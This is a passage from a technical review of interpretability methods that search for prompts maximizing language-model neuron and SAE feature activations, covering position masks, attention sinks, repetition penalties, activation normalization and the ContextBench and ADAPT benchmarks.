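Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, came closer on text, though they tested no neurons. They used EPO to find prompts that reduce unwanted behaviour, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. One target was a dense direction, the average difference between activations on examples with and without the behaviour. The other combined the encoder directions of the 20 SAE features that differed most between the two sets of examples. The rate of unwanted answers,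 averaged over three behaviours and three models, fell from 62.4% without a prompt to 45.8% with the dense target and 46.4% with the SAE target.

The most effective prompts were mostly incoherent with either target. One found with SAE features read "bob Ancat example, Cat theyena". Saini and colleagues say that the dense target in particular led to copying, where the prompt contains the letter of the preferred answer, but one of their printed SAE prompts also includes "Answerologists: B". Summing 20 features again gives a single mixed direction, so the experiment tests SAE-derived targets rather than single features. Changing the starting text improved readability more than changing the target did. Starting from "I will provide an objective and unbiased evaluation", the search returned "000 I will provide an accurate and detailed", and the rate of unwanted answers fell from 72.3% to 54.2%.

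Recent work on ordinary text also suggests that neurons may be at less of a disadvantage in a search for maximizers than in other uses. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoder features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to imitate a feed-forward block instead of rebuilding a vector. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and tested how easily a unit's activating texts could be told from others. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the strongest examples, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range of activations.

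A maximizer belongs to the top of that range, where the two were close, but it can also go beyond anything in the dataset, which these results don't cover. They also provide little information about narrow phrases. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for a unit matching each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the strongest example for the best transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. A search for one phrase is therefore much more likely to succeed with a feature than with a neuron, consistent with the earlier finding that recognizing "social security" takes several neurons together.

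*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that nobody knows how much SAEs improve on neurons for tracing a model's computations, and that new methods of this type should include a comparison with neurons. It is also unknown how much SAE features improve on neurons as targets for prompt search. The difference may depend on layer depth. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, 58% to 83% of transcoder activations came from features that closely match a single neuron, while such features were rare in early layers. For those late-layer features, searching on the matching neuron instead might return much the same prompt.

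## 2024–2025: which positions count, and repeated tokens

A target neuron or feature has an activation at every position of the prompt, so a search needs a rule for turning these values into one score. Under a poor rule, a prompt can score highly because of where a token appears or because it repeats one word. Work from 2024 and 2025 explains fairly well how these artefacts arise, but offers much less evidence that position masks and repetition penalties help.

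### Two kinds of position mask

The first kind of mask leaves positions out of the score. If $a_i(t)$ is the activation at position $i$ and $S$ is the set of positions that count, the search might maximize

$$a(t) = \max_{i \in S} a_i(t)$$

The search can still change the tokens outside $S$, and it will do so whenever that raises the activation at a later position.

The second kind fixes tokens. The search never swaps them, but their activations still count toward the score unless it also excludes them. The story task in ContextBench works this way, allowing only one sentence to change. Graham and colleagues also built a variant of EPO that fixes tokens temporarily. Every 15 rounds, it keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, plus a random quarter of the others, while a second language model rewrites the rest.

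Fixing a token without excluding it from the score can stall a search. In the models discussed here, an activation depends only on the token at that position and the tokens before it, so a fixed first token has the same activation in every candidate. If that activation is 40 and the score is the highest activation at any position, every candidate scores 40 until a later position exceeds it. Until then, the gradient provides no guidance.

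### Why the first position is different

The very large values at the first position, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced to early feed-forward blocks, occur alongside attention sinks, which are positions that take up spare attention weight. Each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the positions it can see, even when none of them is useful. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the first position as an ideal place for the spare weight because every later token can see it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found sinks across language models, including small ones. They did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters when the researchers replaced the usual attention with a version whose weights need not add up to 1.

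The large values help create the sink. Normalization turns the vectors that carry them into nearly the same sparse vector, whatever the token, and some heads learn to attend to that vector.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 Small, vectors at the first position are more than ten times as long as those elsewhere, except in the earliest layers and the last one. SAEs trained on layer 8 of that model always learned a feature for the first position, and its activation there was usually between 14.6 and 14.8. A search for this feature's highest activation would reach about 14.7 with any opening token, whatever the rest of the prompt contained.

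Which position to mask depends on the model. Many models receive a special start token before the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compared training setups and found that if the start token always came first in training, removing it later also removed the sink. Models trained without a start token formed a slightly weaker sink at whatever token came first. Llama models don't seem to fit the first pattern, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues got massive activations from almost any token in the first position. Measuring the length of the vectors at the first few positions is safer than assuming that the whole effect occurs at the start token.

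The precaution is still necessary with newer designs. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a separate, learnable sink meant to take the spare attention. It did so in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the final design omitted the learnable sink.

### Leaving it out when SAEs are trained

SAE developers often exclude these positions from the outset. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, which both Graham and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues later used for prompt search. They collected no activations from start tokens, end tokens or padding (the blank tokens that bring texts to equal length), and left these tokens out of their evaluations too. For the SAEs they trained on a chat model, they also excluded the fixed text that opens the user's turn. The vectors for that text are much longer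 than others and are the same in every document.

Long vectors matter so much because SAE training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction. If one vector is ten times as long as the others and the SAE makes the same percentage error on all of them, that vector adds 100 times as much to the total error as each of the others. In a text of 1,024 tokens, it would account for about 9% of the total.

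Gemma Scope SAEs still return feature activations on the start token, but they were not trained on it, so those values have no tested meaning. A prompt search on these features should therefore leave the start token out of the score. There is less reason to exclude the first ordinary token after it, which was included in training.

Masking only the first position will miss some spikes, because full stops and line breaks can cause them too. Excluding any position whose vector is, say, ten times the typical length would be more thorough, but it would also hide the response of any target that really depends on those tokens.

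### " increa", " secon" and " maneu"

Strange opening tokens can also appear for reasons unrelated to activation. When Shabalin and colleagues ran their search on Gemma 1 2B, the first position after the start token kept filling with " increa", " secon" and " maneu", which look like the beginnings of longer words. This happened because the model, given only the start token, concentrated its predictions on unusual tokens like these. The search drew replacement tokens from those predictions, but the fragments kept appearing even when the researchers turned this off, because they incurred a lower fluency penalty.

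This preference can be strong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gives " increa" a probability of 10% in first place and an ordinary word 0.01%. The surprise is then 2.3 for the fragment and 9.2 for the word, so choosing the fragment lowers the average cross-entropy of a 20-token prompt by about 0.35. At $\lambda = 20$, the strongest penalty that Shabalin and colleagues used, this improves the prompt's score as much as 6.9 extra units of activation would.

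Excluding the first position from the activation score would not have helped, because the search selected the fragments for their fluency. Banning the three tokens would probably have let the next unusual predictions replace them. Shabalin and colleagues instead put a fixed chat prefix before the prompt, consisting of the start token, a marker that opens the user's turn, the word "user" and a line break. The model then predicts how a person might begin a message, so the opening tokens made sense but were still not very varied.

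The prefix puts every prompt inside a chat, where a feature for the opening of a news article or a program might respond less. The score should also exclude the prefix, given the long vectors that Lieberum and colleagues mention. Dropping the first token from the cross-entropy average instead would remove the reward for the fragments without changing the context.

### Last, highest or mean activation

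After masking, the search still has to combine the activations at the remaining positions. Suppose a four-token prompt has activations of 40, 2, 3 and 9, and the 40 is an artefact of the first position.

| Score | All positions | First position left out |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 9 | 9 |
| Highest | 40 | 9 |
| Mean | 13.5 | 4.7 |

If the strongest activation in ordinary text is 10, the prompt appears to reach four times that maximum without the mask, but only 9 with it. The mask also changes the feedback the search gets. Under the highest-activation rule, replacing the last token with one that has an activation of 1 lowers the score from 9 to 3 with the mask, but doesn't change the score without it.

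Scoring the last position avoids the artefact as soon as the prompt has two tokens. Cardoso and colleagues use this rule, but their search begins with single tokens, so the rule only works there if a start token comes first. The rule also limits where a trigger can go. If a feature fires on one particular word, only a swap at the last position can raise the score much, and in a 12-token prompt only one random swap in twelve lands there. Cardoso and colleagues' search can be set to change later positions more often, which is a milder version of fixing the early ones.

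Scoring a prompt by its highest activation is less restrictive because the trigger can be anywhere. Tokens after the peak can't affect it, so the end of the prompt may be arbitrary, or chosen only for fluency. A reader can cut off the text after the peak without changing the peak activation.

The mean suits features that stay active over a long stretch, such as one for French text. For a feature that fires on single tokens, it creates a strong incentive to repeat them. Cardoso and colleagues measure how concentrated a feature is by taking its strongest dataset examples and averaging

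$$\text{locality} = \frac{\max_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

A value of 1 means that a single token carries all the activation in each example. For such a feature, the mean activation over a 12-token prompt is a twelfth of the peak, and the obvious way to raise the mean is to add more copies of the trigger. Cardoso and colleagues used this measure to choose a varied set of features, but it could also help a researcher choose a scoring rule.

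Graham and colleagues compared the highest activation with the mean on 102 Gemma features and concluded that the mean worked worse. EPO beat the strongest dataset examples on 95.9% of features when the highest activation was both the target and the measure of success, but on 67.3% when the mean was both. The dataset examples should have been easier to beat on the mean, because Neuronpedia, the database they came from, had selected them for their highest activation. Plain GCG improved with the mean, from 68.8% to 75.2%, and some of its outputs combined high means with fairly low cross-entropy. Repetitive text would produce that combination, but Graham and colleagues do not say whether these outputs were repetitive.

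The comparison has weaknesses. It changed the metric along with the target. Some of the normalized means were in the hundreds or strongly negative, which suggests that the researchers sometimes divided by a number close to zero. They also measured activation and fluency, but not whether people understood the prompts. Still, the highest activation seems a better default target for features that fire on a few tokens.

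### How a search ends up with "foo foo foo"

To see how the search for Cardoso and colleagues' hypothetical "foo" feature gets stuck, suppose, with made-up numbers, that the feature's activation is 10 on "foo", 12 on "foo" directly after "old", and 0 on everything else. The search scores the last position and can only add tokens on the right.

1. It tries single tokens. "Foo" scores 10 and "old" scores 0, so it keeps "foo" and drops "old".
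2. It adds a token. "Foo old" scores 0, because the scored position is now "old", while "foo foo" scores 10.
3. It continues from "foo foo" and reaches "foo foo foo", still with a score of 10.

The best prompt contains "old foo", but to reach it the search would have to keep a prompt that scores 0 when others score 10. Cardoso and colleagues therefore also let the search insert a token at a random place in the middle, drawn from the model's predictions there. Inserting "old" before the last token of "foo foo" gives "foo old foo", which scores 12. GCG's swaps can make the same improvement, since they can change an earlier token and leave the last one in place.

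Repeated copies don't raise the score in this example; they are there because every other addition lowered it. By contrast, when the score is the mean over tokens, repetition raises it even if the search can make any change. For example, "foo foo foo" averages 10, while "the other foo" averages only 3.3.

A fluency penalty can make repetition worse. Suppose a 12-token loop repeats one word, with a surprise of 9 for the first copy, 5 for the second and 0.5 for each later copy. The average is about 1.6, compared with 3.7 for ordinary text. With $\lambda = 3$, the lower penalty gives the loop an advantage over a normal sentence equivalent to 6.4 units of activation. Cross-entropy is a reasonable measure of fluency overall, but it is unreliable at very low values. In a small test by Graham and colleagues, it had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings of fluency.

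The search can stop rewarding loops without penalizing them. Cardoso and colleagues' method has an optional threshold $\tau$ and penalizes only the cross-entropy above it:

$$\text{score}(t) = a(t) - \lambda \max(0,\ \mathrm{CE}(t) - \tau)$$

With $\tau = 4$, the penalty applies to neither the loop nor the ordinary sentence, so it doesn't favor either one. It therefore does little against repetition that raises the activation itself.

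### Penalizing repeated tokens

Researchers who search for adversarial prompts, which make a model break its rules, have also used explicit repetition penalties. A simple version counts the surplus copies of each token. If $c_v(t)$ is the number of times token $v$ occurs in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the share of surplus copies is

$$R(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \max(0,\ c_v(t) - 1)$$

The search then subtracts $\mu R(t)$ from the score. Twelve copies of "foo" have $R = 11/12$, while a 12-token sentence that uses "the" twice and repeats nothing else has $R = 1/12$. With $\mu = 6$, each surplus copy in a 12-token prompt lowers the score by 0.5, so the search still adds a copy if it raises the activation by more than 0.5.

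An n-gram block is stricter. It rejects a candidate if any sequence of $k$ tokens occurs twice, that is, if there are two different positions $i$ and $j$ with

$$(t_i, \ldots, t_{i+k-1}) = (t_j, \ldots, t_{j+k-1})$$

For $k = 2$, the block rejects "foo foo foo", which contains the pair "foo foo" twice, but allows "foo foo". It also allows "foo a foo b foo c", where no pair recurs. The count penalty applies to that prompt, but also to normal repetition of words like "the". Both rules miss variants such as "quite" and "Quite", which are usually different tokens, unless the search lowercases the text before comparing.

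No published study seems to have tested whether a position mask or a repetition penalty makes maximizers easier to interpret. Shabalin and colleagues judged their chat prefix by looking at the results. Cardoso and colleagues asked people to rate prompts, but the raters compared complete methods, so we can't tell from the ratings what the middle insertions contributed. Testing either the mask or the penalty would require running the same search on the same features with and without it, then showing the prompts to raters who don't know which version produced them.

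### When position or repetition is the answer

Some targets respond to position. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) identified single neurons in early layers that produce the large values at the first position, such as neuron 7890 in layer 1 of Llama 2 7B. Setting these neurons to zero made the vectors at that position much shorter. A researcher who masks the first position while searching for this neuron's maximizer will find something else it responds to and may never learn its main role.

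SAEs also learn features that track a token's position. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, searched for them among the Gemma 2 2B features active on more than a tenth of all tokens. They ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and checked whether each feature's strength rose or fell with distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Features for position in a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, and those for position in the whole text occurred throughout the model. One feature in layer 5 responds to the beginnings of sentences.

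A short prompt is a poor way to study some of these features, with or without a mask. One of the most active features in GPT-2 Small grows stronger as the text goes on. A 12-token prompt is too short to activate it fully, so the search would appear to stall. For the first-position feature, masking the first position leaves only weak activations that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes as uninterpretable, and probably interference. Before a search, a researcher could try a few dozen random tokens in first position, one at a time. If they all produce nearly the same high activation, the target probably responds to the position, and there is no need to search for a special token.

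Repeating a token many times can also have much the same effect as putting it first. In Llama 2, many heads in the first attention layer attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has no other token to attend to, which is how the model identifies it. In a long run of identical tokens, the later copies have few different tokens to attend to, so the layer treats them much like a first token and the same neurons produce large values. Yona and colleagues also prove that, as the run grows, the internal state at its last token approaches the state that token has on its own. The effect took about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B, and some tokens never produced it. Most searches use prompts of 10 to 20 tokens, which are far too short for it, but a search over very long prompts could bring the first-position artefact back at positions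 that no mask covers.

A repetition penalty does the most harm when the target detects repetition. SAEs for GPT-2 Small repeatedly learned a feature that responds most strongly to series of dates, chapter numbers, punctuation, chess moves and phrases repeated word for word. An n-gram block would exclude the repeated phrases but allow many of the dates and chapter numbers. The search might then return only numbered lists, which would lead the researcher to an explanation that is too narrow. The problem would be worse for Shabalin and colleagues' feature 5373, which responds to the same token several times in a row. Penalizing that pattern would make the search more likely to return artefacts such as the single "shenan".

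The feature for "quite" is harder to judge. Its strongest prompts contained so many copies of the word that Shabalin and colleagues showed the most fluent and least activating ones instead. The fluency penalty probably did not cause the repetition, because the repetitive prompts were at the high-activation end of the results. The extra copies therefore seem to have raised the score, which in this search was the dot product rather than the SAE's activation.

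A penalty would have produced a more readable prompt but hidden this effect. A more informative test would be to replace every copy in one of the repetitive prompts, except the one at the scored position, with neutral words and measure the SAE activation again. If the activation hardly changes, the copies were filler and a penalty does no harm. If it falls a lot, the feature responds to more than a single "quite", and the explanation should mention the repetition.

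## 2025: scaling activations by what real text reaches

Once a search has a rule for which positions count, each prompt gets a single activation, but that value is hard to interpret alone. An activation of 12 may be the highest that ordinary text produces for one feature and a weak response for another. Cardoso and colleagues found that features in later layers of Gemma 2 2B typically reach much higher values than features in earlier layers. A method's raw activations may therefore rise with depth even if the method works no better on later layers.

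The effect of a fluency penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. A penalty of 6 halves the score of a prompt with an activation of 12, but lowers the score of one with an activation of 60 by only a tenth.

### Maxima, quantiles and ranks

The simplest remedy is the activation ratio, which divides a prompt's activation by the dataset maximum $M$:

$$r(t) = \frac{a(t)}{M}$$

An activation of 12 with $M = 12$ and an activation of 60 with $M = 60$ both give a ratio of 1. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) had already used this kind of scaling on image models. It divides each unit's activations by that unit's largest absolute activation in the dataset, so that units ranging from 0 to 1 can be compared with units ranging from 0 to 10. Dividing leaves zero unchanged, which is useful because zero means the pattern is absent.

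The drawback is that $M$ comes from a single token, so enlarging the sample can raise it but never lower it. Neuronpedia's page for one Gemma feature draws on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. Suppose the highest activation in that sample is 40, and a sample a hundred times larger contains a passage that reaches 55. The ratio for a prompt with an activation of 50 then drops from 1.25 to 0.91.

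A high quantile depends less on one passage. Let $Q_p$ be the value that a share $p$ of the feature's active tokens do not exceed, and divide by that instead:

$$r_p(t) = \frac{a(t)}{Q_p}$$

The quantile has to be taken over active tokens only. In a sample of a million tokens, a feature that is active on 0.01% of them has 100 positive values and 999,900 zeros. The 99.9th percentile over all tokens is about the 1,000th highest value, which is zero, so the ratio would be undefined. Over the 100 active tokens, the 95th percentile is a positive number that about five tokens exceed.

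Rare features still need a large sample. A feature active on 0.001% of 4.7 million tokens has about 47 active tokens, so only two or three exceed the 95th percentile, and the 99th percentile is practically the maximum. Features with many weak, accidental activations are also a problem, because these activations lower the quantile and inflate the ratio.

A third measure is the rank a prompt would take among the strongest dataset examples. Cardoso and colleagues later reported both the activation ratio and the rank among the top 15 examples. Rank doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, and a single outlier in the dataset can change it by only one place. But a prompt just above the dataset maximum gets the same rank as one at five times the maximum.

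These measures can disagree. Suppose a feature's five strongest examples reach 60, 25, 24, 23 and 22, the 95th percentile over active tokens is 20, and a search finds a prompt that reaches 30. The activation ratio of 0.5 suggests that the search stalled, but the quantile ratio of 1.5 and the rank of 2 suggest that it did well and that the example at 60 needs a closer look.

### What changes when a target is rescaled

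Dividing a single target by a positive number $c$ doesn't change which prompt scores highest. In plain GCG, every entry in the gradient table shrinks by the same factor, so the shortlist stays the same and the candidates keep their order. The difference appears only when the search weighs the activation against something else, such as cross-entropy:

$$\frac{a(t)}{c} - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(t) = \frac{1}{c}\Big[a(t) - c\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(t)\Big]$$

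Dividing the activation by $c$ therefore has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by $c$. A researcher can leave the activations unscaled and set $\lambda = \rho M$, where $\rho$ is the penalty for one unit of cross-entropy, expressed as a fraction of the dataset maximum $M$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.6 units of activation for a feature that peaks at 12 and 3 units for one that peaks at 60.

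Scaling the target also requires changing the penalty strengths. Thompson and colleagues used strengths from 0.1 to 10, which suited a neuron with activations up to about 10. If they had divided that neuron's activation by 10 and kept the same strengths, the penalty per unit of cross-entropy would have ranged from a tenth of the scaled maximum to ten times that maximum. Strengths from 0.01 to 1 would reproduce the original search.

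Stopping rules depend on scale in the same way. Suppose a search stops after 30 rounds without a gain of 0.5. It can then stop despite gains of almost 10% of the maximum for a feature that peaks at 5, but continue for gains of only 0.5% for one that peaks at 100. A threshold of 1% of $M$ would require the same relative gain for both features.

When an input is optimized for several neurons at once, scaling their activations can change which input scores highest. Baeumel and colleagues looked for groups of BERT neurons that respond to a given word. One of their two selection methods divided each neuron's activation by its highest activation on any vocabulary item. But when they optimized an input for the whole group, they maximized the average of the raw activations. Suppose one neuron can reach 40 and another only 4. An input that produces 40 and 0 averages 20, so it scores higher than an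 input that produces 30 and 4, which averages 17. After dividing by the maxima, the averages are 0.5 and 0.875, so the second input scores higher.

### How ContextBench tested SAE features

Graham and colleagues used the activation ratio to compare search methods in ContextBench. They chose 205 SAE features by hand from the middle and later layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They left out features active on more than 2% of tokens or less than 0.001%, and varied the rest in three respects:

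- Density is how often the feature is active. For Gemma, low meant less than 0.1% of tokens and high meant more than 0.5%.
- Vocabulary diversity is how many different tokens activate it. A detector for the word "off" is at the low end, and a feature for German text is at the high end.
- Locality is how concentrated the activation is. A feature may fire on a single question mark or stay active through a whole passage of fiction.

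Each property had three levels, and each of the 27 combinations had at least two features, so that a method would not look good merely because its test set was full of single-word detectors.

Graham and colleagues ran EPO three times per feature, starting from different snippets of web text, with 36-token prompts and 150 iterations. They compared it with GCG and with two variants of their own. EPO-Inpainting temporarily fixes the most active tokens while a second model rewrites others. EPO-Assist shows the language model GPT-4o the search's current prompts every 50 iterations and has it write new ones, which then compete with the rest. They also asked GPT-4o to write prompts without a search, after showing it Neuronpedia's description of the feature and its strongest dataset examples.

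For each method, they reported the strongest outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing. The upper limit is meant to remove gibberish, and the lower limit is meant to remove repeated words.

These are the results for the 102 Gemma features:

| Method | Outputs within the range | Features with such an output | Mean activation ratio | Beats dataset examples |
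|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 754 of 838 | 101 | 3.11 | 95.9% |
| EPO-Assist | 811 of 948 | 101 | 3.56 | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 831 of 968 | 101 | 3.79 | 96.9% |
| GCG | 124 of 306 | 80 | 2.11 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 261 of 612 | 75 | 0.45 | 17.3% |
| Dataset examples | 803 of 1,011 | 99 | 0.85 | – |

The range fits human writing less well than Graham and colleagues intended. It excluded about a fifth of the dataset examples, which are real text, and 57% of GPT-4o's outputs, compared with 10% of EPO's. GPT-4o writes fluently, so most of its excluded prompts were probably too predictable rather than too strange. Without the range, GPT-4o's mean ratio rises from 0.45 to 0.68. The lower limit of 3 is close to the average of 3.7 that Thompson and colleagues measured on short stretches of the Pile, while the upper limit of 9 is almost five standard deviations above that average. The comparison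 is rough because their figures come from another model and shorter texts, but it suggests that the lower limit removes a good deal of normal prose along with the loops.

GCG has a low mean even though it has no fluency penalty, probably because it kept one prompt at a time while EPO kept eight. Keeping eight gave EPO other prompts to work from when one stopped improving, and probably more candidates per iteration. The range doesn't explain the gap, since without the range GCG still averages 2.18 and EPO 3.33. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of the features for which both had an acceptable output. The two new variants beat standard EPO on only 57% and 60% of features, and the 95% confidence interval for EPO-Assist runs from 47% to 66%, so it may be no better than EPO at raising activations.

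If a feature fires on a single word, ordinary text probably already contains its best trigger, so even a successful search should end with a ratio near 1. The benchmark's results are consistent with this. The best method's mean ratio was between 1.7 and 2.1, depending on density, for features with a narrow vocabulary that fire on single tokens, and between 3.7 and 8.2 for features with a broad vocabulary that respond over a phrase.

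Graham and colleagues did not ask people to interpret the SAE prompts, but they describe two cases in which the search corrected an explanation. Dataset examples suggested that one feature responds mainly to recent celebrities, but the EPO-based methods activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another feature fires mostly on the number "1". Neuronpedia's description of it was misleading, and the prompts that GPT-4o wrote from that description activated it less.

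### Ratios that should be impossible

The dataset examples in ContextBench have activation ratios from −1.77 to 35.38, a range the paper does not explain. If Graham and colleagues had measured the examples and the dataset maximum in the same way, no example could exceed 1. The negative values are also odd, because the kind of SAE they used for Gemma outputs only zero or positive activations. They may have measured activations before the SAE sets weak responses to zero, and compared them with a maximum that Neuronpedia had calculated differently. The highest-activation rule may also have selected a spike on the start token, which their Gemma SAEs were not trained on.

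A few features can distort the means. On dataset examples, the activations of two frequently active features with a narrow vocabulary averaged 11.18 times their supposed maximum. If these two contributed as many examples as the average feature, excluding them would lower the overall mean for dataset examples from 0.85 to about 0.64.

The results are much more extreme when the target is the mean activation over the prompt, where EPO's ratios range from about −120 to 651. A denominator close to zero would produce such numbers. In a made-up example, the reference passage has 36 tokens, one with a value of 30 before the SAE's cut-off and 35 with a value of −0.8. The mean is 0.056, so a prompt with a mean of 5 gets a ratio of 90. If the 35 weaker values are −0.9 instead, the mean is −0.042 and the same prompt gets a ratio of −120.

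Medians are less sensitive to such cases. For the mean-activation target, EPO's mean ratio was 17.6 but its median was 4.1. Graham and colleagues give no medians for the highest-activation target. Their win rates are more reliable than their means, because dividing two prompts' activations by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher, though a negative number would reverse the order. EPO's 95.9% win rate against dataset examples is therefore better evidence than its mean ratio of 3.11.

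Bad denominators could also have affected the search itself. The main text describes the search target as the maximum activation, but the appendix describes it as the normalized maximum activation. If the search used the normalized value, a denominator 35 times too small would have made the fluency penalty 35 times weaker relative to the activation. Recomputing each maximum with the same code and position mask used for the prompts, and excluding features whose maximum is close to zero, would prevent most of these problems.

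### Copied words survive any scaling

Scaling can't prevent a search from copying the target word into the prompt, since a prompt that scores highest by copying still scores highest after division. In the 20 stories that Graham and colleagues inspected by hand, EPO-Assist inserted the word twice, compared with 8 times each for EPO and GCG. EPO-Assist asks GPT-4o to write natural sentences based on the search's candidates without being told the target word, so GPT-4o may often have dropped the word when it didn't fit. With so few stories, the difference could still be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.06).

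The cross-entropy range is of limited use here. It rejected every GCG output in the story task, whether or not the output contained the target word, but an otherwise fluent sentence with the word copied in can pass. Graham and colleagues propose banning the target word, which would catch such copies, but they did not test the ban.

### Matching the whole distribution

Quantile normalization adjusts a whole set of values to match another distribution, which goes further than dividing by one quantile. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used this method to test explanations of features. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features on one feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, and 32 of those features are active at each token. The average feature is therefore active on slightly less than 0.1% of tokens, so its 99.9th percentile over all tokens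 is zero.

They gave Llama 3 8B a written explanation of a feature and a passage of text, and asked it to rate how strongly the feature should respond to the last token. Llama predicted high activations far too often. To correct this, they replaced each prediction $y$ with

$$\tilde{y} = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{pred}}(y)\big)$$

$F_{\text{pred}}(y)$ is the share of Llama's predictions for that feature that are at or below $y$, and $F_{\text{true}}^{-1}$ returns the real activation at the same quantile of the feature's distribution. If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens and Llama makes 10,000 predictions, only the ten highest stay above zero.

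The method needs a lot of data because features are rarely active. Paulo and Belrose estimated the true distributions from 10 million tokens, but were limited to 10,000 predictions per feature. With 1,000 predictions, an average feature would have only about one value above zero, and the results were much worse.

Even with 10,000, replacing all the transcoder's activations with normalized predictions harmed the model about as much as replacing the transcoder's output with zeros. Without normalization, the harm was far greater. Llama correctly identified inactive features only about 80% of the time, which would mean around 6,500 false positives per token. Normalization corrected the scale of the predictions and removed many of these false positives, but it also set some correct predictions to zero and did not make the explanations more precise.

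A prompt search could borrow the idea by using the percentile $F_{\text{true}}(a(t))$ as its target. Unlike division, this would give every prompt above the dataset maximum the same score of 100%. Raising the activation further would not improve the score, and a fluency penalty would determine how those prompts ranked. A simpler version caps the activation ratio at 1.

Suppose $M$ is 40 and each unit of cross-entropy subtracts 0.1 from the ratio of activation to $M$. One prompt has an activation of 100 and a cross-entropy of 9, and another has 42 and 4. Without the cap, they score 1.6 and 0.65, so the search keeps the first, stranger prompt. With the cap, they score 0.1 and 0.6, so it keeps the second, more natural one. However, the capped search could no longer reveal a trigger stronger than any in the dataset. A percentile based on a finite sample also rises in steps, so it would need smoothing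 before GCG could use its gradient.

No published search seems to optimize an activation divided by a quantile or converted to a percentile. Cardoso and colleagues scaled their results by the dataset maximum, but their search, too, used the raw activation minus a penalty.

### Units of ordinary spread

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposed stating a neuron's activation $x$ in units of its own ordinary variation:

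$$z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on ordinary input. Thompson and colleagues had standardized against random tokens, so a high score only showed that a prompt activated the neuron more than random tokens did. Wilam uses ordinary Python code as the baseline to find which of OpenCoder-1.5B's 147,456 feed-forward neurons respond to a part of the language, such as a "for" loop. For each neuron, Wilam takes the average $z$ over prompts with real loops and subtracts the average over prompts where the word "for" has another role, such as in a comment. A result of 2 means that the loop itself raises the activation by $2\sigma_0$.

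Wilam measures $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ separately for 20 kinds of position, which combine four classes of token with five parts of the prompt. In prompt search, if first-position spikes had their own baseline, a spike of the usual size would get a $z$ near zero instead of the highest score in the search. Merging the 20 kinds into fewer changed which neurons ranked as most responsive. The new sets overlapped with the original ones by a median of 73% to 87%, depending on how Wilam merged the kinds.

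A standardized response can also change because its unit changes, even if the raw response stays the same. Over OpenCoder's training, the neurons' ordinary spread shrank. The standardized response grew for 144 of 169 Python constructs, but the raw response fell for 148. Wilam therefore uses raw values to compare response sizes between stages of training. Comparing activation ratios across models requires the same caution, since their denominators also differ.

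Wilam did not search for prompts, and the unit suits neurons better than SAE features. Suppose a feature is active on a share $q$ of tokens, always with the same strength. Working out its mean and standard deviation gives

$$z = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

for every active token, whatever the strength. A feature active on 1% of tokens gets a $z$ of about 10, and one active on 0.01% gets about 100, although both are responding at their normal level. For sparse features, $z$ therefore mostly measures rarity, and a maximum or quantile over active tokens is a better guide to how strong a response is.

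## 2026: separate search groups and human ratings

Dividing an activation by the dataset maximum can reveal that a search has stalled, but doesn't restart it. ADAPT, which Cardoso and colleagues released in February 2026, addresses stalling partly by running three groups of prompts that don't compete with each other. When the researchers asked people to rate how understandable the prompts were, ADAPT's scored higher than GCG's. But the two methods differ in so many ways that the separate groups may not be the reason.

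### How ADAPT searches

GCG usually starts from a random prompt, whereas ADAPT first runs a beam search, which grows many short prompts at once and keeps the best ones at each length. A run with the benchmark's settings goes as follows.

1. Start from 5,000 prompts of one token each. Each of the three groups has its own starting set.
2. Make 32 longer versions of each prompt, by adding a token on the right or inserting one at a random place in the middle. Draw the new tokens from the model's own predictions.
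3. Score the last position, keep the 30 best prompts in each group, and repeat until the prompts are ten tokens long.
4. Begin the main phase with the best prompts from any stage, so some may still be shorter than ten tokens.
5. In each of 25 rounds, choose at random between gradient swaps, as in GCG, and swaps that the model's predictions suggest. Test 32 candidates for each prompt.
6. Subtract the fluency penalty, choose which prompts to keep, and start the next round.

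Swaps from the model's predictions need no backward pass, so ADAPT carries 20 prompts into a round that uses them and only 10 into a gradient round. Each group keeps its two best prompts, however well the other groups do. The remaining 14 slots, or 4 in a gradient round, go to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best, but no group can take more than twice its proportional share.

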